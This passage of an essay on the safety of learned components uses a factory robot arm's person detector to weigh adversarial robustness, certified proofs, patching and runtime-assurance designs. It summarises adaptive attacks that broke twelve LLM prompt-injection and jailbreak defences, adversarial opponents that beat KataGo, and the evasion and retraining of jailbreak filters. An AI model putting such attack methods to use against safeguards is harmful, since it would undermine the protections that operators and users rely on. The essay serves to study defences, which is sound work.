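| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

All three models date from 2023 or 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 models from the same ranking, none newer than 2024. It lists one at 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10, although Croce and colleagues list that model at 73.10 percent. Even the best classifiers get about a quarter of these tiny pictures wrong under attacks too faint for most people to notice, whichever figure is right.

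Even these figures can overstate a model's robustness if the attacks used to measure it are weak. Croce and colleagues show one model scoring 58 percent under a simple attack and 52 percent under a stronger one on the same fifty pictures. When researchers applied the standard attacks to published defences, almost all were weaker than their inventors had reported, according to the abstract of *RobustBench*.

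The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared defended classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the defended ones were, on average, 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. A person-detector with the same trade-off would miss more workers even when nobody is attacking it.

Resistance to one kind of change does not reliably carry over to others. On a thousand pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored 74.4 percent, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22 and 39 percent. Adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of image damage, but in a factory with a steam leak, accuracy in fog would matter more than the average.

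Defences for language models have done worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve of them, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the new attacks |
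|---|---|---|
| Careful instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A second model that filters the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the rest |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

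Many of the original evaluations had used fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using a loop much like the one for pictures. The attacker proposed several texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. In some runs a language model proposed the texts. In others a program followed the gradient, which is less reliable for text than for pictures because words can't change by small amounts. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition. On a subset of the tasks, the best automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the people, taken together, succeeded every time.

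Attacks adapted to a defence succeeded far more often than fixed ones. A standard collection of injections succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but a defence's ability to recognise those injections carried over little to other attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes full knowledge of the defence. Unskilled attackers would do less well, and Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against them. They warn against comparing the figures for different defences, because the tasks differed. They also point out that an evaluation of this kind can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that the evaluators tried hard to break it and failed.

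### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input within some limit, including those that no attacker has tried. Researchers call a classifier certifiably robust for a given picture when they have proved that no change to the picture smaller than a stated size *ε* alters its answer.

A toy example shows how such a proof works. Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and return the total, or zero if the total is negative. Take a detector with two brightness values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two such units:

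*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The detector reports a person when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 0.35. For the picture (0.9, 0.2), the sum is 0.8. If an attacker can shift each value by up to 0.1, then *x*₁ is at least 0.8 and *x*₂ is at most 0.3, so *h*₁ is at least 0.5. Since *h*₂ can't be negative, the sum is also at least 0.5. That is above 0.35, so no attack within the limit can hide the person.

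If the attacker can shift each value by 0.2, the same reasoning guarantees only 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the proof fails. But the detector is safe, because the true minimum is 0.4. The guaranteed value is too low because the reasoning uses each unit's lowest value separately, even though *h*₁ is lowest when *x*₂ is high and *h*₂ is lowest when *x*₂ is low.

An exact method considers every possible combination of units returning zero. Within each combination, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can easily find its minimum. Two units have four combinations, but 300 units have up to 2^300, or about 10^90. Clever methods skip most of these, but exact proofs still work best for small networks. For larger ones, researchers generally use cautious bounds instead.

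Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. Croce and colleagues cite the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues that developed it as an example of a defence with provable guarantees. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer gets a share *q* of the votes, then no change to the picture of total length less than

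*R* = *σ* Φ^−1(*q*)

can alter the winner. Here Φ^−1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Since the system estimates *q* from a finite number of votes, the guarantee comes with a confidence level instead of certainty. With *σ* = 0.5 and 99 percent of the vote, *R* is about 1.16 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length √3, about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't even cover that, let alone a printed shirt.

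Certificates like these also apply to one picture at a time. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeded. Like any other accuracy figure, it depends on which pictures were in the test, so it can change if the weather in the pictures changes.

Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs and each one has a physical meaning. Suppose a small network sets the arm's speed from the distance and speed of the nearest person. Engineers might prove that it returns zero for every permitted combination of inputs in which the distance is under a metre. That would guarantee the small network's behaviour, but it would protect the worker only if the distance were right, and in this factory the distance would come from the camera and the detector.

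Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993. A proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may not match the world. Engineers in other fields allow for this by making parts stronger than their calculations require, but software has no clear equivalent.

The mismatch between what engineers can prove and what they need is especially wide for the person detector. They can write a formula for "no small change to the pixels alters the answer" and sometimes prove that it holds, but they have no formula for "the detector finds every person". A detector can therefore be certified as robust on a picture in which it misses a crouching man, as long as it also misses him after every small change to the picture.

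### Whether more capable models will outgrow the problem

Some people expect these weaknesses to disappear as models become more capable, and some evidence supports them. Croce and colleagues list an older standard network at 39 percent accuracy on ImageNet pictures with accidental damage such as blur and noise, and a 2022 network developed to handle such damage at 68 percent. Larger networks also seem to withstand attacks better, provided developers train them for it. Three networks from one 2020 study, from smallest to largest, had accuracies of 25, 35 and 38 percent under attack. In Zscaler's 2026 test with the fake licence key, the agent declined to pay with 22 of the 26 language models.

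Zscaler's page was a fixed attack, however, and Nasr and colleagues showed that resistance to fixed attacks can be poor evidence of security. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, with Google's Model Armor filter in front of it. Newer models may well do better, but better models can also help attackers, since two of the three automated methods used a language model to write or improve the attacks. Great skill on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee security either. Go-playing programs that outclass every human player have lost to opponents trained to find their weaknesses.

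Even if the optimists were right about all future models, the managers would still have trouble with their test. Showing that a detector misses a tenth as many people takes a test ten times as long. Kalra and Paddock noticed the same problem with self-driving cars, whose safety becomes harder to measure as they improve because there are fewer failures to count. A future detector might therefore deserve the managers' trust long before testing could justify it.

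For flight controls, *Design for Validation* recommends that engineers accept this limit and choose a design whose reliability does not directly depend on quantities they cannot accurately determine. The fence fits this recommendation because it works regardless of the detector's miss rate next winter, which engineers cannot accurately determine.

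## Fixing each failure as it appears, and removing its cause

The managers might reply that nobody holds other software to this standard. They could take down the fence, watch the arm, and fix the detector whenever it misses somebody. Most software companies work roughly like this. A team observes a failure, fixes it, ships the new version and resumes what it was doing. The fix is often a hotfix, a quick change that stops one observed failure without removing its cause.

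When engineers fix each failure as it appears, they spend their time on failures that have really happened, and users get a repair in hours instead of months. Ordinary use also reveals problems that no designer would have thought of. The team can still look for the cause later, although the next failure may well happen first. The value of this approach depends on how many cases each repair covers, and a repair to code usually covers more than a repair to a learned component.

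### What a repair covers

Suppose a bug makes the arm's controller check only the first box that the detector returns. If that box surrounds somebody standing safely outside the zone, the arm keeps moving even when a second person is inside. An engineer who finds the faulty line can describe every situation in which it does harm, including those that have never come up. She changes the line so that the controller checks every box, and adds a regression test, which recreates the failure and runs on each later version, so that the bug can't come back unnoticed.

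When the detector misses a crouching man, the team has no line of code to correct, but it can retrain the detector on photographs of crouching men. It can also add a filter, typically a second learned component that recognises pictures the detector is likely to get wrong and stops the arm. Or it can write a rule by hand, such as "treat any low, wide shape in the zone as a person".

The team can easily check that the repair corrects the few failures it has seen, but it needs the repair to correct every picture that the detector gets wrong for the same reason. The engineer could work out from the controller's code which inputs would trigger its fault, but nobody knows which pictures will trigger the detector's, because nobody knows whether the trouble was the crouching, the hidden legs or the downturned face.

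Retraining leaves *C* unknown as well. The new photographs may have improved the detector on crouching people in general, or only on men who crouch beside this conveyor. The handwritten rule has a clear *C*, but a man standing behind a pallet falls outside it because he is neither low nor wide. A regression test on the old pictures confirms only that the detector now gets those pictures right. Finding out what remains of *B* requires looking for more failures after the repair. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with a program that plays Go.

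### The Go program that kept losing

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capturing enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, uses a neural network to assess positions and searches possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

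In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first successful attack exploited the rules for ending and scoring a game of Go. Play ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The opponent secured one corner and left a few stray stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as though it had already won, and the opponent then passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training the opponent took 0.13 percent of the computing power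 used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand. Their rule let it pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside permanently safe territory. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, which was about as strong as the original.

But when the researchers ran the same kind of search against the patched version, it produced an opponent that drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 percent, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well above the best human players. It also won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at the same level, so the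 weakness predated the patch. It was also more serious than the first weakness, because the pass attack had only worked against KataGo with little or no search. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic opponent won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues gave the opponent about 50 percent more training, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the network using 4,096 visits.

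In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more systematically. The first was the developers' own method of training on hand-picked positions, which by then had run for much longer. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the researchers alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest opponent and an opponent to beat the latest KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network works outwards from small neighbourhoods, which its developer had suggested might be why it misjudged large rings.

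| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or its replacement's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (network of December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions (network of December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions (network of May 2024) | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, by the last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
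| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, by a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented it from recapturing. The developers added examples of this attack and of the latest cyclic attack to the training positions in February 2024, but the May network still lost to an attack that used a bigger ring.

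These defences partly worked. The separately trained opponent that won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding each new attack took far more computing power than defending against it, 18 times as much in total. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against enough different attacks. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how its 2025 and 2026 successors would fare.

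Still, the rings differ in ways that hardly matter to a human, and people can easily teach a novice to defend against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning whatever the novice learns. The cause hadn't been identified, so nobody could remove it. The network's design has been more or less ruled out, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training a program against copies of itself, but they haven't shown this. Go should also be an easy case, since the moves are limited, the program is far better than any human, and the researchers knew which weakness they wanted to fix.

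### Old flaws in new places

Repairs to ordinary code can also miss the cause of a failure, even though that cause can be found. The best evidence comes from zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a repair. Maddie Stone, then at Google's Project Zero, a team that studies such flaws, found that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to previously disclosed flaws (Stone 2021, *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*). The share was at least 9 out of 18 in the first half of 2022 (Stone 2022) and 17 out of 41 for that whole year (Stone 2023, *The ups and downs of 0-days*).

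Some of the earlier repairs to Windows and to Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, had blocked only the route that a demonstration attack had taken, and attackers reached the same flaw by another route. A repair to Apple's iOS made the program check whether a certain size was too large, but not whether it was too small. Developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, closed a flaw in 2013, but a change in 2016 reopened it, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. A regression test might have caught the problem with the 2016 change. Stone judged that more thorough repairs and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days of early 2022.

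The counts include only flaws that attackers exploited and somebody then detected, so they don't mean that 40 percent of repairs fail. They do show that attackers can often save work by starting from the last repair. Stone recommends that engineers find the underlying flaw, look for the same pattern elsewhere and check that the repair covers both. She acknowledges that this thoroughness can conflict with getting a repair to users quickly. Zero-days have continued to appear since then. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

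Sometimes engineers can remove the cause of a whole class of flaws. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it should leave alone, as when 300 characters overflow a space meant for 256. The older languages C and C++ allow such mistakes, whereas newer ones such as Rust rule most of them out before the program runs. As Google wrote more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 percent over six years (Google, 2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20 percent for the first time.

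These are shares of a total, so a rise in other kinds of flaw would also have lowered them. Safer languages also do not prevent logic errors. But the method is instructive because Google concentrated on new code and did not need to rewrite all the old code. Engineers went on patching old flaws one at a time, which works much better when new code adds few flaws of the same kind.

There is no comparable language for person-detectors, in which a detector that misses people would fail to compile. Until there is one, each new round of training can reintroduce the kinds of flaws that the last repair removed.

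### Waymo and the school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a driverless taxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, driving around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo replied that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which the car approached. The company said it had already made improvements and would make more in its next release, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

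Waymo finished updating its software by 17 November. Three days later the school district of Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, asked the company to keep its taxis off the road while children were getting on and off buses. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had refused and had received a 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo pointed to its overall crash record, which it says is far better than that of human drivers. Its safety chief told KSAT that the company also believed the November update had made its cars better than people at handling school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

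In December the company filed a voluntary recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles, and the remedy was the software it had already installed. Violations continued, and the count in Austin had reached 23 by late January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025.

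The NTSB's preliminary findings on one of the Austin cases show why another software update might not have been enough. On 12 January, a Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the stopped bus and nobody crashed.

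So taxis passed stopped buses for more than one reason. In Atlanta, according to Waymo, the car could not see the signals. In January, the car had stopped, but a person gave it the wrong answer. More pictures of school buses would not fix the second cause. The district's proposal would have prevented both kinds of violation during those hours without anyone having to find out why they happened, though passengers would have had to travel another way.

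In the autumn of 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo declared the remedy complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said in response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

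Repeated patching may therefore have worked eventually. The record since March is encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and it depends on somebody recording and reporting each violation. Violations were also rare before then, since Waymo said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. As of December the company knew of no injuries from the problem, but in one of the Austin cases a child was still in the road when the taxi drove past, and a difference of a few seconds might have led to a death. Waymo has publicly described a software issue without saying whether a learned component was at fault, so the case is better evidence about patching a complicated system than about patching a detector.

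### Responding faster

Some researchers accept that every defence will eventually fail and try to make patching good enough to cope. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences against language-model jailbreaks within hours of release. They proposed watching for successful jailbreaks and then quickly blocking all similar ones.

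Peng and colleagues tested five ways of doing this. Each began with proliferation, in which a language model studies one successful jailbreak and writes many more in the same style, each asking for something different. The most effective method used these extra examples to retrain a filter, a separate language model that screens requests before the main model answers. They tried it on three main models against six jailbreak strategies, starting from a single successful example of each strategy. They tested it on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the filter had learned from simpler ciphers.

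Retraining cut the success rate of the same type of attack by 99.6 percent and of the altered versions by 93.6 percent, while refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Proliferation accounted for much of this reduction. When the filter learned only from the original examples, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent when it had up to a thousand extra examples per strategy. In terms of the sets above, proliferation is an attempt to make *C* much larger than *S* before anyone knows the extent of *B*.

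These results are much better than those of the Go defences, but the test was easier. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas the Go researchers trained new opponents against each defended program. Nasr and colleagues later showed with adaptive attacks how much that difference matters for language models. Peng and colleagues themselves warn that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks around it.

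Later work has strengthened the case for updating filters. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that one fixed filter blocked 72 percent of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50, 20 and 12 percent of those disguised in three ways it had not been trained on. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that trains continually against a program that keeps developing new attacks. The filter caught an average of 95.0 percent of harmful inputs across nine benchmarks.

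*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative successor, which runs in a commercial product at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Several of the researchers work there. When staff confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful content is getting past the filter, language models write and check about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system then retrains the filter from scratch on these and all the examples kept from earlier rounds, so engineers can discard a bad round without lasting effects. It releases a new version only if the filter's F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 falls when the filter misses harmful text or blocks harmless text.

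A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on the other, an attack written in a language with little training text, and staff took over.

Ming and colleagues publish the filter's scores after every round of patching. Before the first round, the filter scored 58 on harmful requests disguised in mathematical symbols. Five rounds of patching against other threats raised that to 69, and the sixth, which dealt with mathematical disguises, raised it to 97. The filter also scored 92 on a published attack of the same kind that was not in its training data. So a good patch can cover a whole type of attack, including examples absent from the training data, and still do little about the next type.

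The 16 to 24 hours also leave out the time before anybody notices an attack. Ming and colleagues tested the method from *AdaptiveGuard*, which retrains a filter when incoming text looks unusual. Two kinds of misinformation looked ordinary, so the method never retrained the filter to catch them. Sangfor partly gets around this by relying on customer reports. A bank, for example, can point out that the filter is letting through requests for help with gambling.

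### When patching is enough

Peng and colleagues suggest that rapid response works best when developers notice jailbreaks quickly, repair them quickly and can tolerate each failure. A little arithmetic shows how these conditions interact. Take a single flaw in the arm's detector, and write *i* for the share of misses that injure somebody, *q* for the chance that anyone notices a given miss, *λ* for the number of misses a day and *T* for the days that a repair takes. On average the detector will miss 1/*q* people before somebody notices. If the arm keeps running during the repair, it will miss another *λT*. The expected number of injuries from this flaw is therefore

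*i* × (1/*q* + *λT*)

Suppose that one miss in fifty injures somebody, that the flaw causes a miss every ten days and that a repair takes five days. If the engineers review a recording of every visit and spot every miss, the expected number of injuries is 0.02 × (1 + 0.5), or 0.03. If they find out only when somebody gets hurt, *q*, the chance that they learn of a miss, is also one in fifty, and the expected number is 0.02 × (50 + 0.5), or about one injury per flaw. The second case is more natural in a factory, because a worker who walks out unhurt may never know that the detector missed him.

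Faster repairs reduce only the *λT* part, and stopping the arm during the repair removes it. Neither affects the misses that happen before anybody notices, and there will always be at least one. By contrast, an attacker who has found a working jailbreak can use it thousands of times a day, so *λ* is large and a quick repair prevents most of the harm.

The team also has to close flaws at least as fast as it finds them. Sangfor's staff could handle three or four new threats a month by hand, but 15 appeared in two months. Working by hand, they would have left seven to nine open, and the backlog would have kept growing. The automated system left one open. A team with no backlog may still have many flaws to find, as the Go researchers discovered each time they resumed their search. If the arm's detector has thirty flaws like the one above, even the careful engineers should expect about one injury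 by the time they have repaired them all.

Patching is enough when people notice failures quickly, when the harm done before the repair is small and reversible, and when they fix flaws faster than they find new ones. A Go program easily meets the condition on harm, since the worst outcome is a lost game. A filter that lets through gambling advice for a day probably meets it too, but one that lets through a usable recipe for a weapon does not, because nobody can take the recipe back. The school bus case falls in between. Cameras on the buses made violations in Austin fairly easy to notice, and none had caused an injury by December, but the first injury could have been a child's death.

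The arm fails the condition on harm, because retraining the detector after an accident may protect the next worker but can't help the one already injured. Before the managers can safely learn from the detector's mistakes, they need to ensure that a worker it misses doesn't get hurt.

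## Designs in which the learned component is allowed to fail

The most direct way to protect that worker is to change the factory so that nobody gets hurt when the detector is wrong. *Safety* borrows the example of a pressurized tank of flammable gas from the safety engineering specialist Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank burst less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can do more for safety, even on a tank with thinner walls. Training the detector on more photographs of crouching men is like thickening the walls, because it may make errors rarer but does not protect the worker when one occurs.

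Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, draw a similar contrast between two approaches to systems that contain AI. In what they call the trustworthiness approach, engineers try to establish that the learned component itself works properly. The dependability approach, which they prefer, starts from the principle that engineers should rely on a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely. Nobody understands learned components that well, so engineers trust them as little as possible and surround them with simpler parts that check their behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe the choice as one between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They complain that engineers move towards "safe AI" as AI takes over more of a system, when they ought to move towards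 "safe use of AI".

The list of facts on which the arm's safety depends included the claim that the detector returns a high enough score whenever a person is in the zone. No amount of testing could support that claim well enough, so the dependability approach tries to make the arm safe without relying on it. *Safety* suggests checking whether a design has succeeded by deliberately injecting wrong predictions. The factory could make the detector report an empty floor for a whole day, push a dummy towards the arm from every side, and see whether the arm ever hits it.

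### A guard with a safe state

Suppose the detector misses 1 approach in 10,000, a lower rate than 3,000 staged visits without a miss could show. If people go in more often once the fence is down, about 100 times a day, the detector will miss one person every 100 days on average.

A designer can then add a light curtain, a row of parallel light beams across the entrance, each with a sensor at the far end. When anything interrupts a beam, a relay cuts the arm's power. Springs clamp the arm's brakes shut as soon as the current stops, leaving the arm in a safe state. The curtain reacts in the same way to a person, a coat or a pallet, so it doesn't have to recognise people.

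Suppose, again for illustration, that the curtain has 10^−7 dangerous failures an hour, where a dangerous failure leaves the power on when somebody breaks a beam. That is one every 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running. Because the rate doesn't depend on the camera, it stays the same on a wet morning or when somebody wears an adversarial shirt.

The curtain also needs evidence of its own. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that its rate of dangerous failures is below 10^−7 an hour takes 30 million hours without one. Ten thousand identical curtains would accumulate those hours in about four months. A manufacturer with many customers can collect that much evidence, provided the customers test their curtains and report what they find. The detector can't build up a comparable record if its engineers keep retraining it.

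The curtain also depends on assumptions. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in the half second the arm takes to stop, so the curtain must be more than 0.8 metres from anything the arm can reach. It also detects people only as they cross it. A worker who has walked through and is bending over the conveyor breaks no beam, so the arm must stay off until somebody outside presses a reset button. That person must check properly that nobody is still inside. A pressure-sensitive mat that keeps the power off while anyone stands on it would make a careless check less dangerous. Engineers can check all of this with a tape measure, a stopwatch and a wiring diagram.

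The detector is still useful. It can spot a worker five metres away and have the controller finish the current movement and park the arm before the worker crosses the curtain. When it misses somebody, the curtain cuts the power mid-movement, and the factory may have to scrap a part.

This arrangement also makes patching reasonable. Whenever somebody breaks a beam while the arm is moving, the controller can save the pictures and record a miss, so the engineers find out about nearly every miss. At one miss every 100 days they will learn slowly, but a miss can injure somebody only if the curtain has also failed.

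### The Simplex arrangement

Cutting the power works because a stopped arm is harmless. An aircraft has no equivalent, so its guard has to fly it. The Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier, provides for this with three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, and which may be a learned component
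- a simple controller, which engineers have verified and which only has to keep the machine safe
- a decision module, also verified, which chooses between them many times a second.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The simple controller can be limited to one fixed manoeuvre. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, that manoeuvre is a roll followed by a pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

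The difficult part is the rule for taking over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it with two sets of states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the simple controller, taking over there, would keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. Write *R* for the recoverable set, and *x′* for the state the machine will reach after one control period if it obeys the complex controller's next command. The decision module then applies this rule:

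if *x′* is in *R*, obey the complex controller; otherwise switch to the simple one

The rule uses *R* instead of the larger admissible set because a moving arm takes time to stop. Suppose a learned planner slides the arm along a rail towards the press at up to 2 metres a second, and the brakes slow it by 4 metres a second every second. Any position short of the press is admissible. At speed *v* the arm needs *v*²/8 metres to stop, so at full speed it is recoverable only if it has at least half a metre left. The decision module checks every twentieth of a second, in which the arm travels 0.1 metres at full speed. If the arm has 0.65 metres left, it will have 0.55 at the next check, so the planner may stay in control. If it has 0.58 metres left, it would have only 0.48 at the next check, which is too little, so the simple controller brakes now.

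A cruder rule requires no prediction. Engineers shrink *R* by the furthest the machine could move in one period and switch controllers whenever the current state lies outside the smaller set. At full speed, the arm's planner would always have to hand over control with 0.6 metres left, even if it was already braking.

The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. Two controllers that are each stable can make a machine unstable if control switches rapidly between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore has the decision module wait for a dwell time long enough for the machine to settle under the simple controller.

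For a rail and a brake, one line of algebra gives *R*. More complicated machines need approximations, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that guarantees based on lightweight precomputed checks become conservative when the certificates behind them are restrictive. The simple controller then takes over when it doesn't need to, and the factory loses some of the performance benefit of the complex one.

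*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that doesn't require the backup controller to be proven safe in advance. The decision module checks complete sequences of commands as the machine runs and stores the last sequence that passed. If a new sequence fails the check, the machine follows the stored one. Even the backup can therefore be a learned component. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

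Simplex's decision module compares the machine's state with *R*, so it needs a measurement of that state. Sensors in the joints can measure the arm's position without any learning. But if the state also includes where people are, and that information comes from the detector, the safety argument again depends on the detector being right.

### Limits on what the component may command

Sometimes engineers can skip the switching and restrict what the learned component can command. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed, so an arm with a moving mass of 100 kilograms carries 200 joules at 2 metres a second but only about 3 joules at 0.25. If a limiter in the motor drive holds the arm to the lower speed, the planner can choose any path without the arm hitting anybody hard. The arm could still squeeze someone against the press, so it needs a force limit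 as well. Each movement would also take eight times as long, which might cost the factory more than the fence does.

A geofence, one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, limits a vehicle's position. Conventional software compares the vehicle's location with a map and intervenes at the boundary, whatever the onboard AI outputs.

Limits on queries can hinder attackers too. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reported that their attacks on deployed systems with millions of users seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they had full access and knew every software component thoroughly. They therefore suggested that a system stop accepting inputs and revealing its answers after several wrong inputs. An attacker who improves a picture by querying the detector repeatedly would then run out of queries, although the detector itself would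 be no more robust.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

Engineers need a way to decide how many of these protections are enough, and aviation has a strict rule for this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which it has explained as so remote that nobody expects one in service on any airliner. The rule for aircraft wiring, *System safety* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic one. A design in which one part's failure would bring down the aircraft is therefore unacceptable, even if engineers calculate that the part will fail only once in a billion hours. The general rule for aircraft systems contains the same condition, which the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* calls the "no-single-failure requirement".

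A second barrier is useful even when the calculated probability of failure is very low, because the calculation might be wrong, and the barrier can save the aircraft if it is.

One exception to the rule covers escape slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary so much that nobody can work out how probable a failure is. The FAA still requires this equipment to have particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. The arm's detector should be treated the same way.

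Relying on either the detector or the curtain alone to protect the worker breaks the single-failure rule, even with 1,140 years between curtain failures. With both in place, a missed detection or a failed curtain is not enough by itself to hurt anybody, but the engineers have to look for parts that the two share. If both stop the arm through one relay and its contacts weld together, neither can stop it. A careful factory would give the curtain two separate circuits, each able to cut the power, and treat any help from the detector as extra protection.

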